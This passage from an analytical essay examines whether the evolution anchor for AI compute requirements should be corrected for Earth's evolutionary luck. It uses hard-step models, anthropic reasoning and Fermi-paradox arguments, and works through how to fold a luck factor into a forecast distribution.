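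- **The speed of expansion.** In the model, other civilisations already occupy a third to a half of the universe by a typical starting date. If they expanded slowly, we should see regions much larger than the full moon. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever see one coming. We see none, which makes speeds below about a third of the speed of light very unlikely.
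- **The power.** This is how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time. It comes from the number of hard steps, and the paper uses 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

With these values, each expanding civilisation eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet another in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt take two figures from this model: one expanding civilisation per 1e20 planets, and about six hard steps. Neither figure quite matches the model's paper, which gives results per galaxy, not per planet. The paper uses about 1e8 stars for an average galaxy, so one civilisation corresponds to between 1e13 and 3e15 stars (own calculation).

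Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* uses a similar number of planets, about 5e20 rocky planets in the observable universe. Spreading these over the galaxies at the density in Hanson's paper gives one civilisation per 6e13 to 2e16 planets (own calculation). The figure of 1e20 therefore implies that expanding civilisations are 4 to 6 OOM rarer than in the model.

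The six is a setting for the power, which can differ from the number of hard steps in our ancestry. Hanson and his co-authors start by estimating that number. They get 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion habitable years Earth has left and 12.5 from the 0.4 billion years life took to appear, so they use a middle estimate of at least 6. But the power is lower than the number of steps if evolution on Earth also had long delays, and higher if some hard steps happened before Earth formed or are still ahead of us. It also tends to be higher for a whole galaxy than for a single planet. Erdil's estimate that luck adds up to 6 OOM builds on this model, so these corrections matter for it.

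The birth rate depends on a disputed assumption. Center on Long-Term Risk rebuilt the model and applied SSA with the reference class that Hanson's paper implicitly uses, civilisations that have not yet expanded. It found about 85% confidence that no expanding civilisations will appear in the part of the universe we could ever affect. If planets around small, dim, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, we are not early and the model needs no deadline. Someone who is certain that those planets can support advanced life should reach the opposite conclusion. The model's numbers therefore depend on whether those planets are habitable, which we know little about.

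### Why an empty sky need not be surprising

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the absence of visible aliens is puzzling only to people who are overconfident about how many civilisations to expect. Such expectations usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by several fractions, such as the fraction of planets where life begins, and by the average lifetime of a civilisation. Most people who use it enter a single best guess for each factor.

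Using only a best guess for each factor can greatly understate the chance that a galaxy is empty. Suppose the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, 21% of galaxies turn out to be empty, because a few factors are sometimes close to zero.

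Among the real factors, Sandberg and his co-authors are least certain about the origin of life. They treat it as a chance event in a suitable chemical mixture:

fraction of planets with life = 1 − e^(−λ*Vt*)

Here λ is the rate of such events per unit of volume and time, *V* is the volume of the mixture and *t* is the time available. They put the uncertainty in *t* at about 3 OOM and in *V* at 20 or more. The uncertainty in λ is far larger, because the first step might have needed a random search through an enormous number of molecular arrangements. For example, a protein that moved through shapes at random would take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to fold correctly. Real proteins fold quickly only because evolution has shaped them to do so, and nothing had evolved before life began.

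They settle on a distribution with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The table shows the results before and after accounting for different observations.

| Observation used | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median fraction of planets with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars searched | 53% | 39% | 0.09 |
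| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3e-6 |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4e-19 |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3e-38 |

The failure to detect alien signals hardly changes the answer, because searches have covered so little of the galaxy. The absence of alien settlers changes it a great deal, since most estimates put the time needed to settle the whole galaxy at around 10 million years. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether civilisations can and do travel between stars.

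In the last row, the origin of life accounts for nearly all the rarity. When the product of several uncertain factors is small, the factor with the widest range is usually the main reason, because it can take the lowest values. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the rare step is probably in our past, and that the absence of visible aliens is only weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

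But this result is not evidence that brains were easy to evolve. The main calculation assumes, based on published estimates, that intelligence evolves on between 0.1% and 100% of planets with life, so this fraction can account for at most 3 OOM of the rarity of visible aliens. Someone who thinks the fraction could be far smaller would have to attribute more of the rarity to it and less to other factors.

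### How SIA moves the Filter into the future

Under SIA, our existence is evidence that civilisations like ours are common, but the absence of visible aliens is evidence that expanding civilisations are not. Olson (2020) finds in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that SIA favours a higher rate of expanding life, but that our existence at the present time puts an upper limit on that rate.

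Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, calculates a limit from the number of planets whose civilisations could have reached our galaxy by now. At 80% of the speed of light, there are about 1.74e16 of them. If a fraction *f* of planets produces a civilisation that spreads between galaxies, the chance that none of these did is:

(1 − *f*)^(1.74e16)

The absence of visible aliens practically rules out any *f* above 1e-15 and has almost no effect on values below 1e-20. Under SSA, a forecaster keeps her original beliefs about the smaller values, which may span hundreds of orders of magnitude. Under SIA, she also gives more weight to larger values, so she ends up near the highest *f* consistent with seeing no aliens. Finnveden's median is 3.9e-17, which is roughly ln 2 divided by the number of planets, so the starting beliefs have little influence on it (own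 calculation).

But *f* is the product of three chances: that life begins, that intelligence evolves and that a civilisation expands. Only the first two affect how many observers there are in our situation. Suppose one hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on 1 planet in 10^16 and the resulting civilisation always expands, and another is that intelligence evolves on every planet but only 1 civilisation in 10^16 expands. Both predict the same number of visible civilisations, but the second implies 10^16 times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA favours it by that factor. This is why SIA puts the rare step of the Filter ahead of us, as Grace argued in her work on human extinction.

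Under SIA, *p* therefore stays close to 1 despite the absence of visible aliens, and luck adds almost nothing to the anchor. This conclusion requires only a small initial probability that expansion is nearly impossible. Even one in a million would be enough, because the factor offsetting it is so large.

Finnveden excludes this possibility by assuming that at least 1 civilisation in 10,000 expands, because if expansion is practically impossible, nothing we do can affect most of the universe, so we may as well plan as if it is possible. This gives no reason to think the possibility is false, so an estimate of *p* must still account for it. Under Finnveden's assumption, the chance that a planet produces both life and intelligence is about 1 in 10^13 instead of near 1 (own calculation).

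Center on Long-Term Risk makes the stronger assumption that at least 1% of civilisations expand, and SIA again favours low values. In the scenario that best fits the observations, 2.5% of civilisations expand and there are five hard steps, each with an average wait of 75 billion years. If one of those steps was part of the evolution of brains, it would have had about a 0.8% chance of being completed in the 600 million years since the first neurons (own calculation). But the observations mainly constrain the combined difficulty of the five steps, and one step could account for nearly all of it.

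### Which step was rare

Even a forecaster who is sure that the whole Filter is behind us cannot infer *p* from the absence of visible aliens. That absence limits the combined chance of passing all the steps, so how much it changes her estimate of how likely brains are to evolve depends on what she believes about the other steps.

Suppose the steps from lifeless matter to an expanding civilisation must together be improbable by at least 10 orders of magnitude (OOM), and only the improbabilities of the origin of life and the evolution of brains are uncertain. Before considering the absence of visible aliens, a forecaster thinks the evolution of brains accounts for anything from 0 to 10 OOM, with an average of 5. The table shows how that average changes once she takes the absence into account (own calculation).

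| Range she allows for the origin of life | Average for brains after considering the sky |
|---|---|
| 0 to 200 OOM | 5.0 OOM |
| 0 to 20 OOM | 5.6 OOM |
| 0 to 10 OOM | 6.7 OOM |
| 0 to 1 OOM | 9.7 OOM |

With a range for the chance of life beginning as wide as the one Sandberg and colleagues consider, the absence of visible aliens is practically no evidence about how hard it is for brains to evolve. But if life begins easily, the difficulty of evolving brains has to explain nearly all of that absence. Evidence that life begins easily is therefore a reason to raise the anchor, unless some other step was the rare one.

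The best-known evidence of this kind is that life appeared early, within 0.2 to 0.8 billion years of Earth becoming habitable. This is only weak evidence that life starts easily, because a planet that still has several hard steps ahead of it will produce observers only if life starts early enough. With five hard steps in 5.4 billion years, the first would happen this early between 17% and 55% of the time. The early start therefore favours an easy origin of life by at most about 6 to 1, and perhaps by only 2 to 1 (own calculation), which is very little compared with a range of 200 OOM. Finding life with a separate origin on another planet would be much stronger evidence.

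Life might also be common even if it rarely begins, if it spreads between stars as Turchin argues. A rare origin would then no longer explain why we see no aliens, and the rare step would have to be later in evolution or in our future. Under SIA, the rare step is already more likely to be in our future, so *p* need not fall. Under SSA, someone who believed for other reasons that life spreads between stars would have to take more seriously the possibility of a rare step in the evolution of brains.

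Even then, the rare step could be oxygen-producing photosynthesis or the origin of eukaryotes, Watson's two strongest candidates, in which case the anchor would need no correction.

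## Converting luck into extra computation

If some of Earth's luck was in the evolution of brains, a forecaster still has to decide how much computation to add for it. Multiplying the anchor by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of success, adds 12 orders of magnitude if *p* is 1 in a trillion. This assumes that a programmer starts again from the first neurons after every failure, but there are usually options that need less computation.

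When Erdil raised the question on an internet forum, a reader objected that running *N* separate computations and picking the best is far less useful than running one computation *N* times as long. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute the objection to John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, of Shulman and Bostrom). If the objection is right, luck of 1 in *N* is equivalent to much less than *N* times as much computation.

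Erdil agreed, but replied that the problem remains. In an infinite universe nobody can put an upper limit on *N*, so any correction that keeps growing with *N* has no upper limit either, even if it grows as slowly as log log *N*. In practice, the rate of growth matters a great deal. If the correction grew like log log *N*, even Hard Intelligence, at 1 planet in 10^1000, would multiply the anchor by only about 8 (own calculation). In the hard-step model, the correction grows faster than log log *N* but much more slowly than 1/*p*.

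### Restarting and continuing

Hanson's lock-picker has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening all five locks within the hour. If the lock-picker has to close every lock at the end of each hour and start again, success takes about 10,000 hours on average. If opened locks stay open, success takes 111 hours on average, the sum of the locks' usual average times (own calculation).

The same comparison works for evolution. If a run lasts for a time *T* and has to complete *k* equally hard steps, each with an average wait of 1/λ years, the hard-step formula for its chance of success becomes:

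*p* = (λ*T*)^*k* / *k*!

Restarting from scratch takes 1/*p* runs on average. Continuing the same run for as long as necessary takes 1/λ years for each step, or *k*/λ years in total, which is as long as *k*/(λ*T*) runs. The formula for *p* gives λ*T* = (*k*! × *p*)^(1/*k*), so the two values of the luck factor are (own derivation):

restarting: *L* = log₁₀(1/*p*)

continuing: *L* = log₁₀(1/*p*)/*k* + log₁₀(*k* / (*k*!)^(1/*k*))

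The last term is zero for one step and never exceeds 0.43, so continuing roughly divides the luck, in OOM, by the number of hard steps. With *p* = 1e-12 and six steps, λ*T* is 0.03. Each step then takes about 33 times as long as one run, and all six together take about 200 times as long, which adds 2.3 OOM instead of 12.

The table gives *L* for other cases (own calculation).

| Success probability *p* | Restarting | Continuing, 1 hard step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
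|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 6 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1e-12 | 12 | 12 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 1e-20 | 20 | 20 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

The saving comes from keeping completed steps. With a single hard step there is no saving, because a run that has not completed it is no further along than a new one.

Erdil reached a similar result in the same discussion. He assumed a success probability of 1 in 10^20 and about ten hard steps, and concluded that a run 100 times as long would have roughly even odds of success. At that length the chance is still only 2%, and even odds require a run about 210 times as long (own calculation). The difference is a third of an order of magnitude, which is unimportant here.

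His reply to Schulman still holds in this model. With six equal steps, Hard Intelligence would add 167 OOM, which would make the anchor as useless as adding 1,000 OOM would. If a forecaster uses SSA and allows any amount of luck up to an arbitrary maximum, dividing that maximum by six doesn't make it less arbitrary.

### Saving progress

Schulman's objection contrasts separate runs with one long run, but a programmer can also run copies of the same world in parallel. A hard step has the same chance of happening in every year of waiting, so a thousand copies that each run for a million years are as likely to reach the next step as one copy that runs for a billion. When one copy succeeds, the programmer can replace the others with copies of it. This takes the same total computation as one continued run but finishes much sooner.

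A larger population has the same effect if any animal in it could be the lucky one. Doubling the number of animals would halve the time needed and leave the total computation unchanged. Separate planets are inefficient because a planet that has completed five steps out of six cannot pass that progress on to the others.

Saving may also be cheaper than continuing, because evolution can lose what it has gained. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend Carter's model to include evolutionary dead ends and catastrophes that undo an earlier transition. Suppose that there are two hard steps, each with an average wait of 1,000 runs, and that a catastrophe undoes the first about once per run. The costs are then (own calculation):

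- **Restarting from the saved first step:** about 2,000 runs, or 3.3 OOM.
- **Continuing without saving:** about 1 million runs, or 6.0 OOM.
- **Restarting from scratch:** about 2 million runs, or 6.3 OOM, even without any catastrophes.

Frequent catastrophes would therefore remove nearly all the advantage of a longer run, unless the run's progress was saved, in which case it would lose none. Catastrophes would also affect the evidence from timing. Shulman and Bostrom point out that successful planets would be those that completed the vulnerable steps quickly, before a catastrophe could undo them, so Carter's model would underestimate the number of hard steps. They expect the error to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer wait also gives the remaining steps more chances to happen.

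To save progress, the programmer has to recognise it. An animal that has just completed a hard step might look no cleverer than its relatives if the benefit appears only millions of years later. The programmer could save everything and go back when a promising lineage appears, but running many unpromising lineages in the meantime would take extra computation. The formula for continuing is therefore a fair estimate only if each step either spreads by itself or is easy to detect.

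### Unequal steps

The formula also assumes that the steps are equally hard, which minimizes the extra computation. A given *p* fixes the product of the average waits, but the computation needed to continue depends on their sum, which is smallest when the waits are equal. If one step is much harder than the others, its wait accounts for almost all of the extra computation.

The table shows three ways for six hard steps to have the same success probability of 1e-12. It measures waits in runs (own calculation).

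| Average wait for each of the five easier steps | Average wait for the hardest step | OOM added by continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 690 million | 8.8 |

In the last case, continuing takes only 3.2 OOM less computation than restarting, compared with 9.7 OOM less when the steps are equally hard, so two-thirds of the saving in OOM is lost. A forecaster cannot tell from the dates of the steps which row applies, and there is no biological reason to expect the steps to be equally hard. It is at least as natural to assume that each step is ten times as hard as the one before, as with Hanson's locks, where the last lock takes 100 of the lock-picker's 111 hours.

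A single development can sometimes behave like several steps. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* gives the example of a species that needs the right kind of eye, hand, leg and stomach. Evolution gradually adds options for each part, and new species combine these options at random. If the number of options for each part grows steadily and the species needs *n* particular parts, the chance of success grows as the *n*th power of the time. With six parts and a chance of 1e-12 per run, a run 100 times as long would probably be enough, so the luck corresponds to about 2 OOM of extra computation (own calculation).

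In the language example of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, by contrast, the genetic variants are useless individually. Waiting longer therefore does not bring a lineage any closer to language, so this is one hard step and all of its luck counts. Forty yes-or-no features, for instance, have a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of all being right in a single attempt.

A trillion-to-one success is equivalent to guessing 40 coin tosses correctly, with each toss representing a feature needed for language. Guessing them all at once would take extraordinary luck, but a programmer who could test each feature separately and keep the correct ones would need only about 80 attempts, or two per feature (own calculation). The programmer would have to know what to reward, however, and one who already knew which 40 features make language possible would hardly need to search for them by evolution.

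### One-chance steps

If a one-chance step goes badly, for example because the first nervous system to spread has a bad layout, continuing the run does not help. The programmer has to go back to the branching point and try again, on average 1/*q* times, where *q* is the chance that each try succeeds.

The extra computation needed then depends on how soon a failure can be recognised. Suppose only one layout in a thousand can lead to human-level intelligence and that the branching happens near the start of the run.

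- If it takes a whole run to recognise a bad layout, the search takes 1,000 runs and adds 3 OOM.
- If it takes 1% of a run, or 6 million years, the failures cost about 10 runs and the success costs one. The total is 11 runs, which adds 1.0 OOM.
- If it takes 0.1% of a run, the total is 2 runs, which adds 0.3 OOM (own calculation).

The programmer may not be able to recognize a bad layout early, because a layout that limits a large brain need not be a disadvantage to a worm. If hard steps follow the branching, the programmer may also have to wait for them under every layout before giving up on it. If the right branching has a one-in-a-thousand chance and the six equal hard steps after it together take 200 runs, the search would take about 200,000 runs, which adds 5.3 OOM (own calculation).

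Shulman and Bostrom think human engineers might run into similar dead ends but are better than evolution at escaping them by switching to a new approach. A programmer can also try several layouts at once and, unlike natural competition, can prevent the most successful from driving out the rest.

### Which luck a programmer would have to repeat

These conversions apply only to luck that a programmer would have to repeat. Ahuja and Schmidt similarly distinguish what evolution needed to produce human intelligence from what people would need to produce it using an evolution-like method and modern tools.

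| Where Earth may have been lucky | Would a programmer have to repeat it? | Does it belong in *L*? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | No, a program does not have to be alive | No |
| Cell chemistry | No, computers run on electricity | No |
| Stable climate, few large impacts | No, the programmer controls the simulated world | No |
| Neurons | Only if artificial neurons leave out something essential | Probably not |
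| Organisation of the brain | Yes, unless people can design it or copy it | Yes |
| The stretch from apes to humans | Only changes inside the brain | Partly |

Luck in how genomes are organised would be an exception to the first two rows. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument from Baum's book *What is Thought?* (2004) that the genome is a valuable representation for an evolutionary search. With a good representation, a small random change often produces a working animal with a slightly different body or brain, whereas with a bad one nearly every change is fatal. Genomes took shape long before neurons, so if Baum is right, some luck from before the anchor's starting point might belong in *L*. However, a programmer would choose a representation deliberately and could test different ones on small problems first.

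The row on the brain's organisation is the most important. In a review of Cotra's report, summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin argues that evolution searched a far larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover. Brains have complicated networks with signals running in both directions, their update rules are more complex than those of artificial neural networks, and their structure changes during an animal's life.

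Lin suggests estimating the size of this space and then the computation needed to search it, with testing every design as the upper limit. In principle, this could replace the argument from observers, because the fraction of designs that work would show directly how lucky a search has to be. But nobody knows how to define the space, and neither Lin nor Ahuja and Schmidt estimate its size.

A very large search space alone would not prove that evolution was lucky. Baum estimates that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, and concludes that evolution can't have found its designs by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom object that he considers only one planet, when the search may have covered many. But extra planets add little to a brute-force search. A trillion planets with 10^40 creatures each would give 10^52 attempts, while a stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has about 10^60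 possible sequences (own calculation). On any plausible number of planets, selection must explain most of evolution's success, and planetary luck could at most have supplied a few critical guesses.

Repeating the luck in the last row would take much less computation. A programmer who had saved an ape-like brain would need to rerun only the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and could leave out the worms. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10 million. Even if there had always been 10 million of our ancestors, each with a brain that performed 1e15 FLOP/s, the whole period would take 2e36 FLOP, about 50,000 times less than the anchor.

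The total cost is then 1e41 FLOP to reach the ape and 2e36 FLOP for every attempt at the rest (own calculation):

| Chance that one attempt gets from ape to human | *L* from the 1/*p* rule | *L* when restarting from the saved ape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 1.3 |
| 1 in a trillion | 12 | 7.3 |

Luck of less than about 4 orders of magnitude in the human stretch therefore hardly changes the anchor, even if it all came from one step. The figures leave out the computation needed to simulate the environment, which might be higher for apes than for worms. They may also include luck that a programmer could avoid needing, such as getting a voice suited to speech, or knowledge that an AI can get from human text.

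No similar reduction applies to luck in the wormlike ancestor that we share with octopuses, because 93% of the anchor's computation came after it. If a bad layout became apparent only at the end, going back to the branching point would take nearly as much computation as starting again.

### Testing the estimate of up to 6 OOM

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil's answer depends on when the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved. If they all appeared in the last 10 million years, roughly since our lineage separated from gorillas, he adds nothing to the anchor. If some are older, he adds as much as 6 orders of magnitude, which gives a range of 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP.

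The first case relies on the spacing of hard steps. In Ahuja and Schmidt's account, the last hard step should have occurred about 300 million years ago, so 10 million years is too short to contain one. The model predicts even longer average gaps in Hanson's window of 5.4 billion years, from 1.4 billion years with 3 steps to 0.4 billion with 12, which strengthens the argument (own calculation). But with six steps, about 1% of gaps would be 10 million years or less. Shulman and Bostrom draw a more cautious conclusion from the same model, that *at most one* hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

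Whether there were no hard steps or one matters a great deal, because a single step gets no reduction from continuing and could be arbitrarily hard. The timing argument also does not apply to one-chance steps, and its condition is doubtful because crows and octopuses suggest that some of the relevant abilities are much older than 10 million years. So "no correction" is a reasonable best guess for the human stretch, especially as repeating that stretch takes little compute, but timing alone cannot establish it.

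For the second case, Ahuja and Schmidt list Schulman's objection, a figure of one expanding civilisation per 1e20 planets, and a range of 3 to 12 hard steps, but they don't combine them in a calculation. The formula for continuing gives the values of *L* below. The last column replaces 1e20 with 6e13 to 2e16 planets, a range closer to what Hanson's model implies (own calculation).

| Hard steps | *L* at 1 in 1e20 | *L* at 1 in 6e13 to 2e16 |
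|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.9 | 4.8–5.7 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.6–3.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.5–1.7 |

Erdil's limit of 6 OOM is thus close to the result for three steps, the fewest in the range. With the corrected number of planets, every result is below 6 OOM. The derivation supports his figure as a summary of this model, but two features of the model make it a poor guide to the anchor.

The "up to 6 OOM" estimate isn't an upper limit, because it treats the steps as equally hard, which gives the least extra computation for a given amount of luck. With luck of 1 in 1e20, if five of the six steps were barely hard, the remaining one could take about 4e26 years on average. If that step was in the evolution of brains, waiting for it at Cotra's rate of computation would add about 18 OOM (own calculation).

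The other is that most of the luck behind the figure of 1 in 1e20 was probably in early steps that a programmer can skip. These are also most of the steps that make continuing look so efficient. The timing evidence allows about one hard step, or possibly two, since the first neurons. A forecaster who wants to convert luck in the evolution of brains into computation should therefore use the one-step or two-step column of the first table, with a value of *p* for brains alone.

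If six equally hard steps had a combined chance of 1 in 1e20, each would take about 4 trillion years on average. If none of them occurred in the evolution of brains, *L* would be zero. If one did, the programmer would need enough compute for 4 trillion years of animal life instead of 600 million, which adds 3.8 OOM (own calculation). That is within Erdil's range, but it holds only if the early steps were as hard as the one in the evolution of brains.

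Ahuja and Schmidt published their summary as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, and they caution that the numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model. The correction depends even more on how the luck was divided between the steps, and Hanson's model does not estimate that division.

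## Choosing between a higher centre and a wider spread

A forecaster who has worked out a range for the luck factor, *L*, can either move the whole distribution up or leave its centre at 1e41 FLOP and stretch one or both of its tails.

Someone who replied to Erdil's question tentatively suggested keeping the centre where it is and adding about one order of magnitude of spread in each direction, since good and bad luck might cancel. They gave a 10% chance that the requirement is ten times higher than the anchor and a 10% chance that it is ten times lower. The idea has some appeal, because a forecaster who knows nothing about Earth's luck seems to have no reason to favour either direction.

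Erdil answered that the absence of visible aliens makes the two sides unequal, but that argument applies to evolution as a whole, not to the period since the first neurons. A better objection comes from how random waiting times behave.

### How long chance can delay evolution

Suppose that getting from the first neurons to humans depended on a single event with the same small chance of happening in every year. Statisticians call such a wait memoryless, because the time already spent waiting makes no difference to the time still to come. If the average wait is *a*, then:

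chance of waiting longer than *t* = e^(−*t*/*a*)

For bad luck alone to make the anchor ten times too high, Earth must have waited at least ten times as long as average. The chance of this is e^(−10), or about 0.005%, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the proposal's 10%. A wait of only 2.3 times the average, or 0.36 orders of magnitude longer, would put a planet among the unluckiest tenth (own calculation).

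By contrast, the chance that Earth finished in a tenth of the average time or less is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The proposal is therefore almost exactly right about good luck but badly wrong about bad luck. Assuming several steps in a row doesn't correct the error about bad luck. With three equal steps, the chance that the total wait exceeds ten times its average falls to about 1 in 20 billion (own calculation).

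A forecaster actually faces the reverse problem, because she knows how long Earth took (about 600 million years) and has to infer the average. Suppose she starts by treating every order of magnitude for the average wait as equally likely. Her conclusion then depends on her rule for reasoning from her own existence (own calculation):

- **Under SIA**, the two percentages stay the same. There is a 9.5% chance that the average wait is at least ten times Earth's, and a 0.005% chance that it is a tenth of Earth's or less.
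- **Under SSA**, she has to allow for the fact that only planets where the event happened in time have observers, so very long average waits keep their weight. If she allows averages up to 10 OOM longer than Earth's wait, and Earth had a billion habitable years left, the chance that the average is at least ten times Earth's is about 86%. A higher limit would raise it further. The chance on the low side is even smaller than under SIA.

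These figures assume that one chance event accounts for the whole period. If brains instead improved through a long series of small, likely changes, the total time would vary little from planet to planet, and neither kind of luck would matter much.

### Why waste is not bad luck

Evolution could still have used far more computation than necessary, because it was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain uses more energy and can take longer to mature, so natural selection may not favour it even where intelligence is useful. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before the benefits of learning can outweigh its drawbacks. Weak selection for intelligence also slows the spread of each improvement, which delays any later improvement that builds on it. The oversized populations and noisy tests of fitness that Cotra describes could also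 have added unnecessary computation, as could mass extinctions that wiped out promising lineages.

Evolution on other planets would presumably be wasteful in the same ways. Luck is the difference between Earth's run and a typical run of the same process, whereas waste is the difference between that process and what a competent engineer would do. They therefore need separate terms:

log₁₀(FLOP required) = 41 + *L* − *S*

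Here *S* is the number of OOM that engineers could save by avoiding waste. Bad luck could not explain any of the savings that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible (5, 10 or 25 OOM). If Earth had been 10 OOM unluckier than a typical planet with the same animals, evolution on the typical planet would get from the first neurons to humans in about three weeks. At 5 OOM it would take 6,000 years (own calculation). An engineer might save that much by changing the procedure, for example by testing a simulated animal's abilities with far fewer operations than its brain would perform over a lifetime.

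*L* and *S* can both be large. If correcting for Earth's luck adds 6 OOM and engineers can save 10, the requirement is 1e37 FLOP, which is below the anchor even though Earth was very lucky. Someone who treated the waste as bad luck would get the same total but also conclude that human-level intelligence evolves more easily on most planets than it did here.

Some waste varies between planets and can count as luck. Earth, for instance, may have had unusually long delays. But the anchor would be ten times too high only if delays that a typical successful planet avoids took up 540 of the 600 million years. The two best candidates for such delays are the 200 million years before oxygen approached its modern level and the 186 million years of the Mesozoic. Even if brains made no useful progress in either period, leaving out both would lower the anchor by only 0.45 OOM (own calculation). A typical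 planet probably has some delays of its own, so the true correction is smaller.

Population size could make a bigger difference, because tiny worms account for most of Cotra's total. With a tenth as many worms and otherwise the same history, evolution would have used about a tenth of the computation. Nobody knows whether Earth is crowded compared with other planets where intelligence evolved. That uncertainty is a fair reason to allow some chance of a negative *L*, but an equally good reason to allow for the typical planet being more crowded than Earth.

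If the 10% on the low side was meant to cover waste in general, it is probably unnecessary, because the left skew in Cotra's distribution already covers at least some of the savings.

### Adding luck to a spread of 5 OOM

The effect of *L* is easiest to calculate if we ignore the skew, treat the logarithm of the requirement as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 OOM, and assume that *L* is independent of everything else. The mean of *L* then adds directly to the mean of the logarithm, and the spreads combine as squares:

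new standard deviation = √(25 + variance of *L*)

Under the proposal, *L* is −1 or +1 with a probability of 10% each, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.2, so the standard deviation rises from 5 to 5.02, a change too small to notice on a graph. If "add about 1 OOM of spread" meant going from 5 to 6, *L* would need a standard deviation of 3.3 OOM (own calculation), but under the proposal its standard deviation is only about 0.45 OOM.

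The proposal also claims to leave the mean alone, and whether it does depends on which mean. The mean of *L* is zero, and the median requirement stays at 1e41 FLOP. But the anchor is multiplied by 10^*L*, and the average of that multiplier is not 1:

0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.81

Good and bad luck therefore cancel out when compute is measured in orders of magnitude, but not when it is measured in FLOP, because a tenfold increase adds much more FLOP than a tenfold decrease removes.

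The arithmetic mean is still a poor summary. In a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 OOM, it is about 29 OOM above the median, so the mean requirement would be nearly 1e70 FLOP before any correction for luck. The mean multiplier is unstable even under SIA, where luck is usually negligible. If the multiplier is 1/*p*, its mean is 23 when a forecaster considers up to 10 OOM of luck and about 2,300 when she considers up to 1,000 OOM, although the median hardly changes (own calculation). The median and the mean of *L* are much safer guides.

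The table shows the same method applied to several beliefs about *L* (own calculation). The last two columns give the chance that the requirement is more than 10 OOM below or above the original anchor.

| Belief about *L* | Mean of *L* | Rise in the median (OOM) | Standard deviation (OOM) | Chance below 1e31 FLOP | Chance above 1e51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
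| 10% chance of −1, 10% chance of +1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.02 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Always 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| Half at 0, half spread evenly from 0 to 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 10% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| Bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The fourth row gives equal weight to Erdil's two answers, no correction and a correction of up to 6 OOM. The fifth uses his rule of thumb, from the discussion under his question *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, that luck of 1 in 10^20 spread over *N* hard steps adds about 20/*N* OOM of computation. It assumes a 10% chance that all of that luck lay in one step of brain evolution, which would add the full 20 OOM.

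### Three ways to describe a belief about luck

**A higher centre** is right for a forecaster who is fairly sure how lucky Earth was. If she thinks *L* is 3, give or take 1, she should move the centre to 1e44 FLOP. She can ignore the extra uncertainty because it raises the standard deviation only from 5 to 5.1 (own calculation).

**A shift with a slightly wider bell curve** suits the fourth row, where there are no gaps between the possible values of *L*. A bell curve centred 1.5 OOM above 1e41 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 5.4 OOM, gives a 1.6% chance of a requirement below 1e31 FLOP (the true figure is 1.5%) and a 5.6% chance of one above 1e51 FLOP (the true figure is 5.8%). Leaving the centre at 1e41 would be a mistake, because this row puts half of the probability on some good luck and none on bad luck.

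A separate branch is better for the fifth row. A single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give a 6.2% chance of a requirement below 1e31 FLOP, three times the true figure (own calculation). The forecaster would then consider low-compute AI more likely because she thought brains might be extremely hard to evolve. She can avoid this by keeping two curves, one with 90% of the probability around 1e41 FLOP and another with 10% around 1e61.

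The last row shows the most common form of this error. A forecaster who worries about hidden luck might raise the standard deviation from 5 to 7 OOM, the usual way to express less confidence. This more than triples the chance of a requirement above 1e51 FLOP, as she intended, but it also more than triples the chance of one below 1e31 FLOP. The possibility that evolution was lucky on Earth doesn't justify the second increase.

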